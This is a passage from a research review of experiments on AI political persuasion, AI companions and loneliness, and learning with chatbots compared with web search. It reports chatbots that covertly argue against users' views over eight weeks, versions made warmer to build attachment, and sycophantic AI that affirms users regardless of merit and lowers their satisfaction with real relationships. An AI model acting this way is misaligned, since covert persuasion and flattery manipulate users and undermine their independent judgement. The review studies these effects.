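About six sevenths of the AI's effect had disappeared. The remainder was still distinguishable from zero, but the human persuaders' effect was not. The AI's lead over people shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5 (interval 0.5 to 2.4). The effect on donations was no longer detectable when participants got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later. Those who had talked to the AI gave about as much as those who had talked to a canvasser or had a neutral chat.

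The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, and about three in ten participants didn't answer it. But response rates were similar in the AI and human groups, and the AI's lead remained after worst-case corrections for attrition like those described earlier.

Most of the fading seems to happen in the first month. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), which Hackenburg also led, found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If the two studies are comparable, the remaining effect fades much more slowly. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but could not make them more confident.

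This fading affects how to interpret almost every number in this field. A campaign that talks to voters the night before an election can benefit from most of the 13-point shift. Someone trying to change a country's views on immigration over several years gets closer to two points from one conversation, unless people keep having conversations.

### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

A political campaign's main alternative to a chatbot may be an advertisement, since campaigns don't usually send skilled debaters to individual voters. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) therefore used advertisements as the baseline in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In August 2025 they randomly assigned Americans to a chatbot, a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds or a placebo such as an unrelated video. They measured the share of people who supported the position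 being argued, which gives larger figures than shifts on a 100-point scale, so the two aren't directly comparable.

The chatbots raised support for making illegal immigrants eligible for in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, and the video raised it by 13.5. All four models raised support more than the video did, from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.

The second comparison, on the minimum wage, went wrong because the video showed up as a blank page. Chen and colleagues instead used a figure from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025). In that study, the video had moved people by 9.7 points, or 5.9 after adjustment for differences between the two samples. The chatbots moved people by 13.6 points. This supports the immigration result but is weaker evidence, because an adjustment that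 removes two fifths of the video's effect could easily be too large or too small. The chatbots' effect would still have been larger without the adjustment.

The 2025 study had found no significant difference between chatbots and videos, so newer models are probably better persuaders. But people spend far more time with a chatbot than with a short video. The chatbot wrote 614 words in a typical conversation, several times as many as fit in a one-minute ad. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the AI's skill from the effect of longer exposure.

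Chen and colleagues also found less support for the idea that information is the main thing that persuades people. Telling the models to rely on information made no difference on average, but it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. This doesn't contradict the result with the slowed-down AI, since a model may use plenty of facts without being told to. It does suggest that the best prompt for one model may not suit another.

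Two large studies from December 2025 tested AI persuasion but included no human persuaders. In the *Science* study, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single message written by the same AI. That gap may depend on the set-up, because Argyle and colleagues (2025) found little benefit from interaction over one generic message. In the *Nature* study, people talked to chatbots that supported a leading candidate in American, Canadian or Polish elections. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, a conversation of about six minutes moved Americans' support by nearly four points out of 100. That is several times the usual effect of a political advertisement, but the advertisement figures came from earlier experiments on different people.

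### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all of these experiments, unlike in ordinary life, researchers arranged the persuasive conversations and paid people to have them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) notes that most research on AI persuasion relies on this kind of enforced exposure.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks and randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy, but only when the topic came up naturally. The second and third groups had an unmodified chatbot, and the third group then had one openly persuasive conversation.

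| | Shift in attitude | Shift on a yes-or-no question about the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 SD | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 SD | 21 percentage points |

The second row helps interpret the first. An effect of 21 points is close to what Chen and colleagues found on immigration, so these people were not unusually stubborn, and opinions on this policy can be changed. Over eight weeks, the covert chatbot had about a tenth as much effect on the attitude scale as an open conversation had in one sitting.

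The result is also reasonably precise. If the groups were equal in size, comparing their final attitudes alone would give a margin of error of about 0.09 SD, and adjusting for people's starting views would narrow it. The true covert effect could therefore be zero or a few times larger than 0.034, but it is very unlikely to be close to 0.36.

Interpreting the average effect of 0.034 SD depends on how often the policy came up. A user who spends eight weeks asking for recipes and help with spreadsheets never hears the chatbot's case. As in the earlier correction for non-compliance, the average over the whole group is roughly the share of users exposed times the effect on those exposed, so very different combinations can give the same result. If a covert conversation worked as well as an open one and its effect didn't fade, 0.034 SD would mean that 9% of the group had one. The covert chatbot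 would then be a powerful persuader that rarely gets a chance. If half the group discussed the policy at some point, the average effect on those users would be only about 0.07 SD. That would mean the chatbot has little effect despite having many chances, perhaps because an argument slipped into an answer about mortgage rates has to be short.

If covert persuasion is limited by how rarely the topic comes up, it will become more dangerous as soon as someone finds a way to raise the topic more often. Raising it more often will make less difference if the covert arguments are themselves weak.

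*Just the Facts* suggests that secrecy itself makes little difference, since telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. So the open conversation probably did better because it stayed on one subject for several minutes, not because people knew its purpose. Some of the covert effect may also have faded by the end of the eight weeks, since the effect of a conversation in the second week had six weeks to wear off. The open conversation came afterwards, so its effect of 0.36 SD was probably measured while it was still fresh. If that effect faded as fast as those Hackenburg and colleagues measured, only about 0.05 SD would be left after ten months.

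The covert group's chatbot also had instructions to persuade, which an ordinary chatbot doesn't. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found in short experiments that chatbots told to argue for one side changed people's views, while the same chatbots in their normal informative mode had no detectable effect. For the informative mode, the confidence interval excluded even the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would be of interest.

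### Where is the persuasion outside experiments?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Several essays in 2026 reached a similar view by looking at elections. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) also thinks AI's advantage over professionals probably doesn't extend outside the lab.

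*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looks for signs of AI persuasion in the 2026 American midterm elections and finds almost none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of that spending, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points, the opposite of what one would expect if the advertisements had produced a late swing. The paper also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

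The election result is weak evidence about the advertisements' effect. Republicans might have lost by more without them, and dozens of other things can make polls wrong. AI-generated videos also differ from the conversations tested in the experiments. The influence operations in OpenAI's first report used much older models, and investigators are more likely to catch clumsy operations than good ones.

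The figures on how many people engage with AI chatbots are more useful. Some campaigns used these chatbots to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes one run by Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those kept the conversation going for an hour or more. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in *Science*, gives a lower figure, with 73 of 8,000 people (about 0.9%) willing to talk to an AI about politics.

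Such a low reply rate shrinks the average effect enormously. If every voter who replied moved by the full 13 points, the average shift among all the voters the campaign texted would be

$$0.017\times 13\approx 0.22\text{ points}$$

and about 0.03 points several months later. Voters willing to text with a campaign's chatbot may also be unusually easy to persuade, or may already agree with the candidate, so even this could be wrong in either direction.

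But most people ignore human campaigners too. They don't answer the door to a canvasser or reply to a volunteer's text, and few watch a political advertisement if they can skip it. A low reply rate is a reason to expect little from any kind of political persuasion, but it suggests that people persuade better than AI only if voters ignore chatbots more than they ignore people. AI can also make up for a low reply rate with volume. CBS News reports that the texting systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. According to Simon, Chen and colleagues' 2025 study estimated that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching people, costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. That would save campaigns money but hardly transform politics, though the estimate predates the models that now beat debaters.

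### Other topics, more time and captive audiences

There are three good reasons not to treat 0.034 SD as the most that covert persuasion can do.

Velez and colleagues tested a single economic policy. People may ask a chatbot much more often about a diet, a medicine, a purchase or a quarrel with their partner, and many of them ask because they haven't made up their minds. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Chatbots could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Telling the chatbot to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theory, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote it. So on some subjects the main protection may be the developer's safeguards rather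 than the user's lack of interest. But the researchers assigned these conversations, and nobody has yet repeated the eight-week experiment on health or conspiracy theories.

Eight weeks is also a short time compared with the years people may spend using an assistant. Whether small effects build up depends on how fast they fade. Suppose every eight weeks of use moves people by $d$, and a share $r$ of any earlier shift survives the following eight weeks. After $n$ such periods the total is

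$$d\,\frac{1-r^{n}}{1-r}$$

With $d=0.034$ SD, the total never exceeds about 0.05 SD if a third of the effect remains each time, which would fit the fading seen after one month. If 80% remains, the total eventually approaches 0.17 SD. If nothing fades, it passes 0.2 SD within a year. The lowest figure seems the most likely for isolated arguments, but repetition may make a belief last longer, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

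The last reason is that some actors don't have to wait for a topic to come up. A company could have its popular assistant mention a policy unprompted, although users would be more likely to notice. A fraudster can spend weeks building a relationship before asking for anything. An employer or a government can require people to use a particular chatbot. A companion app has hours of its users' attention and often their trust. This matters because messages from people we know can be unusually effective, and all the persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were strangers. In these settings, the forced conversation of a survey experiment may be a better guide than eight weeks with a general-purpose assistant.

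How much AI persuasion adds also depends on how often it replaces other persuasion, which Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still have to find out. A conversation adds little if the same person would have heard the same case from somebody else that week.

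## Do AI companions make people lonelier?

A conversation with an AI companion can make people feel less lonely for a while. But the main trials lasting two weeks or more have not found that people ended up less lonely, and the largest found that they ended up lonelier.

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for company or emotional support. Some apps, such as Replika, exist mainly for this, but most people use a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults at the start of the trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. About a third had turned to AI for company or comfort in the previous year, and 4% did so every day.

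### Compared with life as usual

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports by far the largest of these trials. The researchers asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice. These participants could talk about their experiences, feelings, goals or worries. The other half carried on as usual, including any use of AI.

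*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a study of 12,365 people in which some were asked to talk to an AI. The AI group became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives than the control group. Although they rated their AI conversations as pleasant, they also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family in person.

Published summaries of the trial give the direction of these effects but not their size, and in a trial this large even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. If everyone answered the final survey, a rise in loneliness of about 0.035 SD would be significant, though it would move the median person only to about the 51st percentile. These are also intention-to-treat effects, so the effects on people who changed their habits are probably larger.

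The researchers had not predicted harm. In their plan for the trial, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), they wrote that talking to an AI might help people make sense of their worries or keep them dwelling on those worries. It might also make people better at dealing with friends and family, or replace some of their time together. The results suggest that people dwelt on their problems more and had less contact with others. Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation may "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination", leaving someone less inclined to go out or call a friend. But the researchers did not collect the conversations, so they can't check whether this happened.

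The trial also changed two things at once. People in the AI group talked to a chatbot more and spent time every day thinking about personal matters. If writing about their worries in a diary would have made them just as lonely, the AI added nothing to the harm. A third group that kept a diary would have separated the two effects.

All the outcomes were self-reported, and people knew what the researchers had asked them to do. Someone who thinks only lonely people talk to chatbots might rate herself as lonelier after talking to one for a month. This belief seems less likely to change how many dinners she remembers eating alone.

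### Compared with another person

*Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) studied 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, each student had one daily task: texting a chatbot, texting another first-year student or writing a one-sentence journal entry. The chatbot, "Sam", was designed to act like an ideal friend who listened, validated the student's feelings and checked in.

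Only the students who texted another person had become less lonely by the end of the study, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, published by the University of British Columbia (UBC), where Li works. The chatbot did no better than the journal at reducing loneliness, although students reported fewer negative feelings after chatting with it than after writing in the journal.

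Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Li suspects that Sam failed to reduce loneliness because students could not give anything back. Students were more likely to respond with care when texting a person, and feeling useful to someone may help make people less lonely. That is plausible, but the experiment did not randomly vary how much care students gave.

Another advantage of the human partners was that they could become friends. UBC News reports that after the study ended, the students paired with another person were the most likely to keep up the routine. So the trial compared a chatbot with an introduction to a possible friend, not just with text messages written by a human. This is the right comparison for a university choosing between giving its new students a chatbot and introducing them to each other. It is less informative about a student who would otherwise have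 texted nobody, for whom the journal is a better baseline.

With about 99 students per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.4 standard deviations, or perhaps 0.3 after adjusting for students' initial loneliness. The chatbot could therefore have made students slightly more or less lonely than the journal did without the researchers noticing.

### Compared with a video or a word game

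The most favourable evidence comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2026). In one experiment, a short session with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than other activities, including watching YouTube videos, which many people do when they feel lonely. In another experiment, chatting with the companion daily for a week also reduced loneliness.

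Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a summary of a seminar by De Freitas, reports that participants also underestimated how much the companion would help. This makes it harder to dismiss the result as people reporting what they had expected to feel.

These experiments measure relief over minutes or days. The marketing professor Erik Hermann, quoted by Schoenberger, calls them the first rigorous causal evidence of "momentary relief from loneliness". One of the researchers behind them wrote in To Vima that the best apps work well, but that nobody knows yet whether they will be a good substitute for people or isolate their users.

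*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* compared chatting with a companion chatbot to playing word games, another solitary activity that a chatbot might replace. Guingrich and Graziano asked people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing games such as Wordle. Both activities involve sitting alone and typing, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of companionship. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (how people feel about their relationships and community) or effects on relationships.

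But only 155 people finished the trial, which gives a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations either way for a simple comparison. The result is compatible with a useful reduction in loneliness, a worrying increase or no effect.

The Replika group did express a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to after one week and again after two. They averaged about 1.95 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with about 1.5 among the people playing word games. The gap disappeared by the end of the third week. Talking to Replika may have reminded people of what they were missing, but the difference could also be chance, since the study measured so many outcomes at several points.

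People who saw Replika as more humanlike tended to say it had helped their relationships more, but they did not show larger changes on the separate scale of social health. Enthusiasm about a companion is therefore poor evidence that it has improved someone's social life.

### Friendlier and more flattering chatbots

Developers can also change how a chatbot behaves. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of five versions of the same model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The researchers made these versions by adding or subtracting a pattern in the model's internal activity that makes it seek a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming to have feelings or talking about itself. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

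These are the average differences between the versions that sought a relationship and those that avoided one:

| Outcome | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mood straight after a conversation (0–100) | +2.5 points | 1.4 to 3.7 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 points | 3.2 to 8.5 |
| Emotional health after a month (depression, anxiety and wellbeing) | 0.00 SD | −0.05 to 0.05 |
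| Social health after a month (loneliness and social connection) | +0.04 SD | −0.02 to 0.10 |

The warmer versions also made people about 6 points sadder, on a 0–100 scale, when conversations ended. People found them 11 points more engaging than the colder versions in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

For 23% of participants, attachment to the chatbot grew while enjoyment of it fell. The researchers consider this pattern a possible sign of dependence, though it is not a diagnosis of addiction. With warmer versions, about one more person in every 23 showed it. But random variation in people's answers would put some of them in this group. The researchers also tested only for an increase, which makes it easier to reach statistical significance.

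People found moderately warm versions the most appealing and grew most attached to them, ahead of extremely warm ones. The researchers estimated that typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to that level of warmth.

Like the earlier platform experiments, this comparison lacks a group that didn't use a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues partly addressed this with a second trial, in which 1,506 people had a single conversation and came back a month later. People who had discussed personal and emotional topics all month had about the same emotional health as the single-conversation group (a difference of 0.01 SD, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.07). People who had discussed politics were doing slightly better. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so confounding could explain either result.

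In the main trial, which randomly assigned topics, emotional conversations left people with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than political conversations did. This fits the concern that the French trial measured the effect of dwelling on personal matters as well as the effect of AI.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested sycophancy instead of warmth. A sycophantic AI agrees with its users and affirms their reasoning whether or not they are right. In a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, some discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic AI and others with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides.

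By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real social interactions, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, a difference of 0.20 SD. They spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group did. The researchers think that an AI that always seems to understand makes friends seem worse by comparison. In a separate experiment, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI led people to expect that getting a friend, partner or relative to understand them would take more effort.

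One reason for caution is that satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, and one of the trial's main outcomes, how well people felt other humans understood them, did not differ significantly. The trial's no-AI group also answered only the first and last surveys, while the researchers tracked social satisfaction weekly. We therefore can't tell whether flattery lowered satisfaction below what it would have been without AI, or whether the neutral AI raised it. The dilemmas also involved questionable behaviour, such as refusing to help someone, so flattery had more opportunity to cause harm than it would in casual conversation.

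### Small effects and small trials

These studies may disagree less than they appear to. If a month of personal AI conversations made people 0.04 SD lonelier, the French trial could detect it, but the word-game and UBC trials would almost always miss it. Finding no effect in 155 people is therefore consistent with finding a small one in 12,365.

However, sample size can't explain why De Freitas and colleagues found that AI companions clearly relieved loneliness, because a harm too small for other researchers to detect would not produce a benefit.

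### Minutes and weeks

The best explanation for that relief is that a chatbot can make people feel better in the moment without changing how lonely they usually are. Several trials found signs of this pattern. The UBC students felt better after chatting with Sam but were no less lonely two weeks later. The French participants enjoyed conversations that left them lonelier. In the trial of warm and cold chatbots, the warmer versions slightly improved people's mood, but the effect shrank over the month and there was no detectable benefit to their health.

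A hypothetical example shows how both results can be true. A woman's loneliness is usually 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Each evening she talks to an AI companion, and her loneliness falls by 10 points for two hours. After a month, her usual level has risen to 52, perhaps because she now phones her sister less. A researcher who measures her loneliness before and after each chat will find that it falls every time, while one who asks at the start and end of the month how lonely she generally feels will find that it has risen.

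If $g$ is the rise in her usual level, $m$ the relief from a chat and $h$ the hours it lasts, then the change in her average loneliness over a 16-hour waking day is

$$g-m\,\frac{h}{16}=2-10\times\frac{2}{16}=0.75$$

She is slightly lonelier overall, even though every chat made her feel better. If her usual loneliness had stayed at 50, the companion would have lowered her average by 1.25 points, but a questionnaire about how she generally feels might not detect this drop. Temporary relief can be worth having, especially when nobody else is available.

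Nobody has estimated all three quantities in one trial. Researchers could do so by sending short questions to participants' phones at random times of day and giving them a standard loneliness scale at the start and end, as long as they did the same in the control group.

The length of the trial also can't fully explain the difference in results, because the comparisons differed too. The experiments lasting minutes compared the chatbot to specific activities, while the French trial compared a month of chatbot conversations to everything people normally do, including seeing friends. On the same evening, a chatbot could leave someone less lonely than watching YouTube would, but lonelier than dinner with a friend would.

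### Chosen and assigned conversations

Researchers told most people in these trials to talk to a chatbot, whereas people outside experiments usually decide for themselves. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested how much this matters. In two experiments, they asked people whether they would rather talk about an emotional experience with an AI or another participant, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. People knew which they were talking to.

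People who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than the human's, but those who had chosen a human did not. A trial that assigns everyone to a chatbot could therefore underestimate how much the chatbot helps people who would seek one out.

The preference for human support might be even weaker than it looks, because the researchers left out conversations in which either partner sent fewer than three messages. I calculate from their numbers that this removed about 22% of the people assigned to a human listener and 11% of those assigned to an AI. People who want support sometimes get a friend who hardly replies, and the analysis left out cases like that.

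Still, choice doesn't explain the whole disagreement. De Freitas and colleagues found that people who had been told to use a chatbot felt less lonely. Shi and colleagues measured how good a conversation seemed, not whether people were less lonely weeks later, and the French trial shows that loneliness can rise even when conversations are pleasant. In the AI deactivation experiment, people who had chosen to use ChatGPT became less lonely when they stopped, although they mostly used it for practical tasks.

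In the same experiments, people who talked to the AI also became more willing to choose it again, including those who had originally wanted a human. The four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and others showed a similar shift away from humans when conversations turned personal. Because people's preference for a companion may be partly a result of having used it, the fact that millions keep returning is not good evidence that it makes them less lonely.

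### Are lonely people different?

The average participant in these trials was not especially lonely. This matters because an AI companion may replace dinner with friends for one person and an evening alone for another.

The way researchers measure loneliness can also hide benefits. The French trial used a scale from 3 to 9, on which 3 means people hardly ever lack company, feel left out or feel isolated. Someone who starts at 3 can score worse later but not better. In the researchers' pilot study the median was 5, so many people were near the bottom of the scale.

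Suppose that companions raise loneliness by 0.05 SD among the 80% of people who are not very lonely and lower it by 0.10 SD among the other 20%. The average effect is

$$0.8\times0.05-0.2\times0.10=+0.02\text{ SD}$$

The trial would find a slight harm on average, although the companion helped the people who needed it most.

There is little evidence that AI companions make people lonelier. Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether sycophantic AI affected people with weaker social ties differently and found no difference in their main outcomes, but they did not test whether isolated people benefit from having a companion at all. Surveys, including the one by Folk and Dunn, suggest that disconnected people turn to chatbots more. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) describes poor wellbeing among Character.AI users with few social contacts,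 but people with few contacts often have poor wellbeing without a chatbot too.

More encouragingly, Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness afterwards. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of this the chatbot caused. People often join such programmes when they are feeling particularly lonely, and some would have felt better a few months later anyway. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the UBC trial, thinks companions could be valuable for isolated people such as elderly adults, who have fewer chances to meet people than university students do.

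People who fear being judged might also benefit. Across three studies, Shi and colleagues found that people expected a human listener to be more judgmental than an AI by 0.71 SD, but also more emotionally supportive by 0.43 SD. Someone too ashamed to tell a friend about a debt might tell a chatbot. Whether that helps in the long run probably depends on whether they use the chatbot to rehearse telling the friend or to avoid it.

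### How to test who benefits

The French trial can provide the first test, because its plan already compares people who started out more and less lonely. Comparing effects between the two halves of the sample is less precise than measuring the overall effect, since each half has fewer people and both estimates are uncertain. With 12,365 participants, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 0.10 SD between the halves, compared with an overall effect of about 0.05 SD. But even the lonelier half would include many people with friends and family nearby.

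For a better test, researchers could recruit isolated people, for example from the waiting list of a charity whose volunteers phone older adults, and ask them whether they would prefer an AI companion or a volunteer. They would then randomly assign people to get a companion straight away, get regular calls from a volunteer, or wait three months with neither. Researchers could compare the companion group with the waiting group to measure what a companion adds for people who have nothing else, and with the volunteer group to measure what it lacks compared with a person. Because they had asked about preferences first, they could also check whether the companion helped mainly the people who wanted one.

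Such a trial would need about 400 people per group to detect an effect of 0.2 SD. Testing whether the effect depends on people's preferences would take several times as many people. The researchers should measure loneliness and also count visits and phone calls, since a companion could make someone feel better while she loses touch with her last few friends.

Researchers could repeat the deactivation experiment with Replika or Character.AI users instead of people who mostly use ChatGPT for work. That would test how companions affect people who chose to use them, but some participants would become distressed at losing a companion they were attached to. A break of several months, with regular safety checks, would help separate that distress from the loneliness they would feel once they were used to living without the companion.

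## Do AI tools leave people better informed?

People who look up political facts with a chatbot seem to learn about as much as people who use a search engine. On tests of deeper understanding, search engine users tend to do better. Chatbots make mistakes, but so do websites, newspapers and friends. A fair test is therefore whether people end up with more true beliefs and fewer false ones than they would have from the sources they would otherwise have used.

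### Political facts

In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 1,147 people in the UK to research political topics with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine. Each person researched two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. Everyone rated their agreement with eight true and eight false statements before and after doing the research. The two topics a person didn't research served as an extra control for drift in the ratings.

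Research made both groups better at telling true statements from false ones. In the researchers' statistical model, the overall effect of doing research was 0.26, and the chatbots' advantage over search was 0.02 (95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13). The chatbot group finished in about 18 minutes, compared with about 20 for the search group.

The title's "as effectively as" is too strong for these results. The researchers decided in advance to treat any difference within 0.05 of zero as negligible. The trial would show that chatbots and search were equally good only if the whole interval fit inside that range, but it extends well beyond it on both sides. Chatbots could be anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective. The trial does give good evidence that chatbots left people better informed on these topics than they were before.

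A second study, with 1,711 people, compared an ordinary chatbot with versions told to flatter users or to persuade them. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to what people believed. But the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, so its pushes towards and away from the truth may have cancelled out in the average.

In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey compared ChatGPT with Google and with no outside help in two American survey experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People with ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, but not substantively more than people with Google. If the only comparison had been with the no-help group, ChatGPT would have looked like a clear improvement.

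Both tools that Luettgau and colleagues compared have since changed. Most search engines now show AI summaries, and most chatbots can search the web.

### Medical advice

People can still get the wrong answer when using a model that gives the right answer on its own. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of self-triage, or deciding whether and where to seek care. Working alone, language models were right in 57.8% to 76.0% of cases and laypeople in 47.3% to 62.4%. The studies used different cases, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that a layperson with a chatbot should do better than one without.

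*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* reports a randomised trial in which people judged a case, consulted either ChatGPT or a symptom-checking app called Ada, and judged it again. Their accuracy did not improve with ChatGPT, going from 54.8% to 54.2%, but it rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada.

Much of the loss occurred when people decided whether to follow the advice, because they mostly kept their first answer. When they had started with a wrong answer and Ada gave them the right one, they switched to it in only 37% of cases (63 of 170). Keeping their first answer also protected them from bad advice. When they had started with the right answer and Ada gave them a wrong one, they kept their own in 72% of cases (21 of 29).

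To see how much this matters, suppose a tool is right 70% of the time and a person 55% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If she follows advice at the rates seen with Ada, her accuracy with the tool will be

$$0.55+(0.45\times0.70\times0.37)-(0.55\times0.30\times0.28)\approx0.62$$

The second term is the mistakes she corrects, and the third is the right answers she abandons. She gains 7 points from a tool that is 15 points more accurate than she is, so testing the model alone would make its benefit look about twice as large as it is.

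ChatGPT did worse than Ada most clearly in mild cases that people could safely handle at home. People recognised 16.3% of these before using ChatGPT and 8.1% afterwards, whereas with Ada the share rose from 13.1% to 36.9%. Reluctance to take advice doesn't explain the difference, because ChatGPT seems to have made people more cautious. Their recognition of emergencies rose from 68.2% to 90.9%, but this was not statistically significant. The percentages would fit a rise from 15 to 20 correct judgements out of 22.

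A single accuracy score counts an unnecessary appointment and a missed heart attack as equal mistakes. In the earlier chest-pain example, the harm was people wrongly staying at home, and ChatGPT may have reduced it.

The baseline in this trial was each person's own first judgement, but people worried about a symptom often search the web or phone a relative before deciding. The trial can't show whether ChatGPT is better or worse than those alternatives. That comparison would require a control group free to use its usual sources.

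### Remembering facts and understanding a subject

AI summaries can be good at teaching people facts. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) gave people short texts about little-known historical events, such as the Seattle General Strike of 1919, and then asked them factual questions. Readers of ChatGPT's summaries scored 0.48 SD higher than readers of an expert blog post in one experiment, and 0.48 SD higher than readers of Wikipedia in a second, much larger one. Readers of summaries with a deliberate liberal or conservative slant also scored higher than Wikipedia readers.

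These experiments isolate the effect of the writing. All the texts contained the answers to the questions, so nobody could be misled by an invented fact or fail to find the right page. The AI's sentences tended to be shorter and easier to read, which may explain the advantage. But participants took the test straight after reading, and the larger experiment had only three questions about each event, so the test measured a narrow kind of knowledge.

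Web search did better than AI summaries when people had to find information and use it. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants, in which people developed shallower knowledge from AI summaries than from web links, even when the core facts were the same. Melumad and Yun argue that people who follow links have to discover and combine information for themselves.

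In one of the experiments, participants wrote advice based on what they had learned, and 1,501 people rated it without knowing where it came from. According to infoDOCKET's *AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), the raters found advice written after AI use less helpful and less trustworthy than advice written after web search, and were less willing to follow it. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that the participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice. Someone planning her own vegetable garden has more at stake and might read beyond the summary.

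A longer experiment had a similar result. Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026), in *Learning by Chatting?*, asked people to learn about nutrition and meal planning for at least ten minutes a day over eight days, using either ChatGPT or Google with its AI summaries switched off. On average, the ChatGPT group did worse on the final test, especially on questions that required judgement, such as comparing two meal plans. The participants' diaries suggest this was partly because ChatGPT tended to give people a finished product, such as a meal plan, instead of the principles behind it.

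These results are compatible. A clear summary may be the quickest way to learn when a strike began, while comparing several sources may be better for learning how to judge a diet. Someone who only wants to know what to cook tonight loses little by not learning how to judge diets in general.

### Losing the help halfway

People who let an AI do their thinking may also do worse when they have to manage without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this in three experiments. Participants worked through fraction problems or reading questions, and a random half or so had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given it the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough. For the last three questions, the assistant disappeared without warning. These are the results for those three questions:

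| Experiment | Solved: lost AI | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: lost AI | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |
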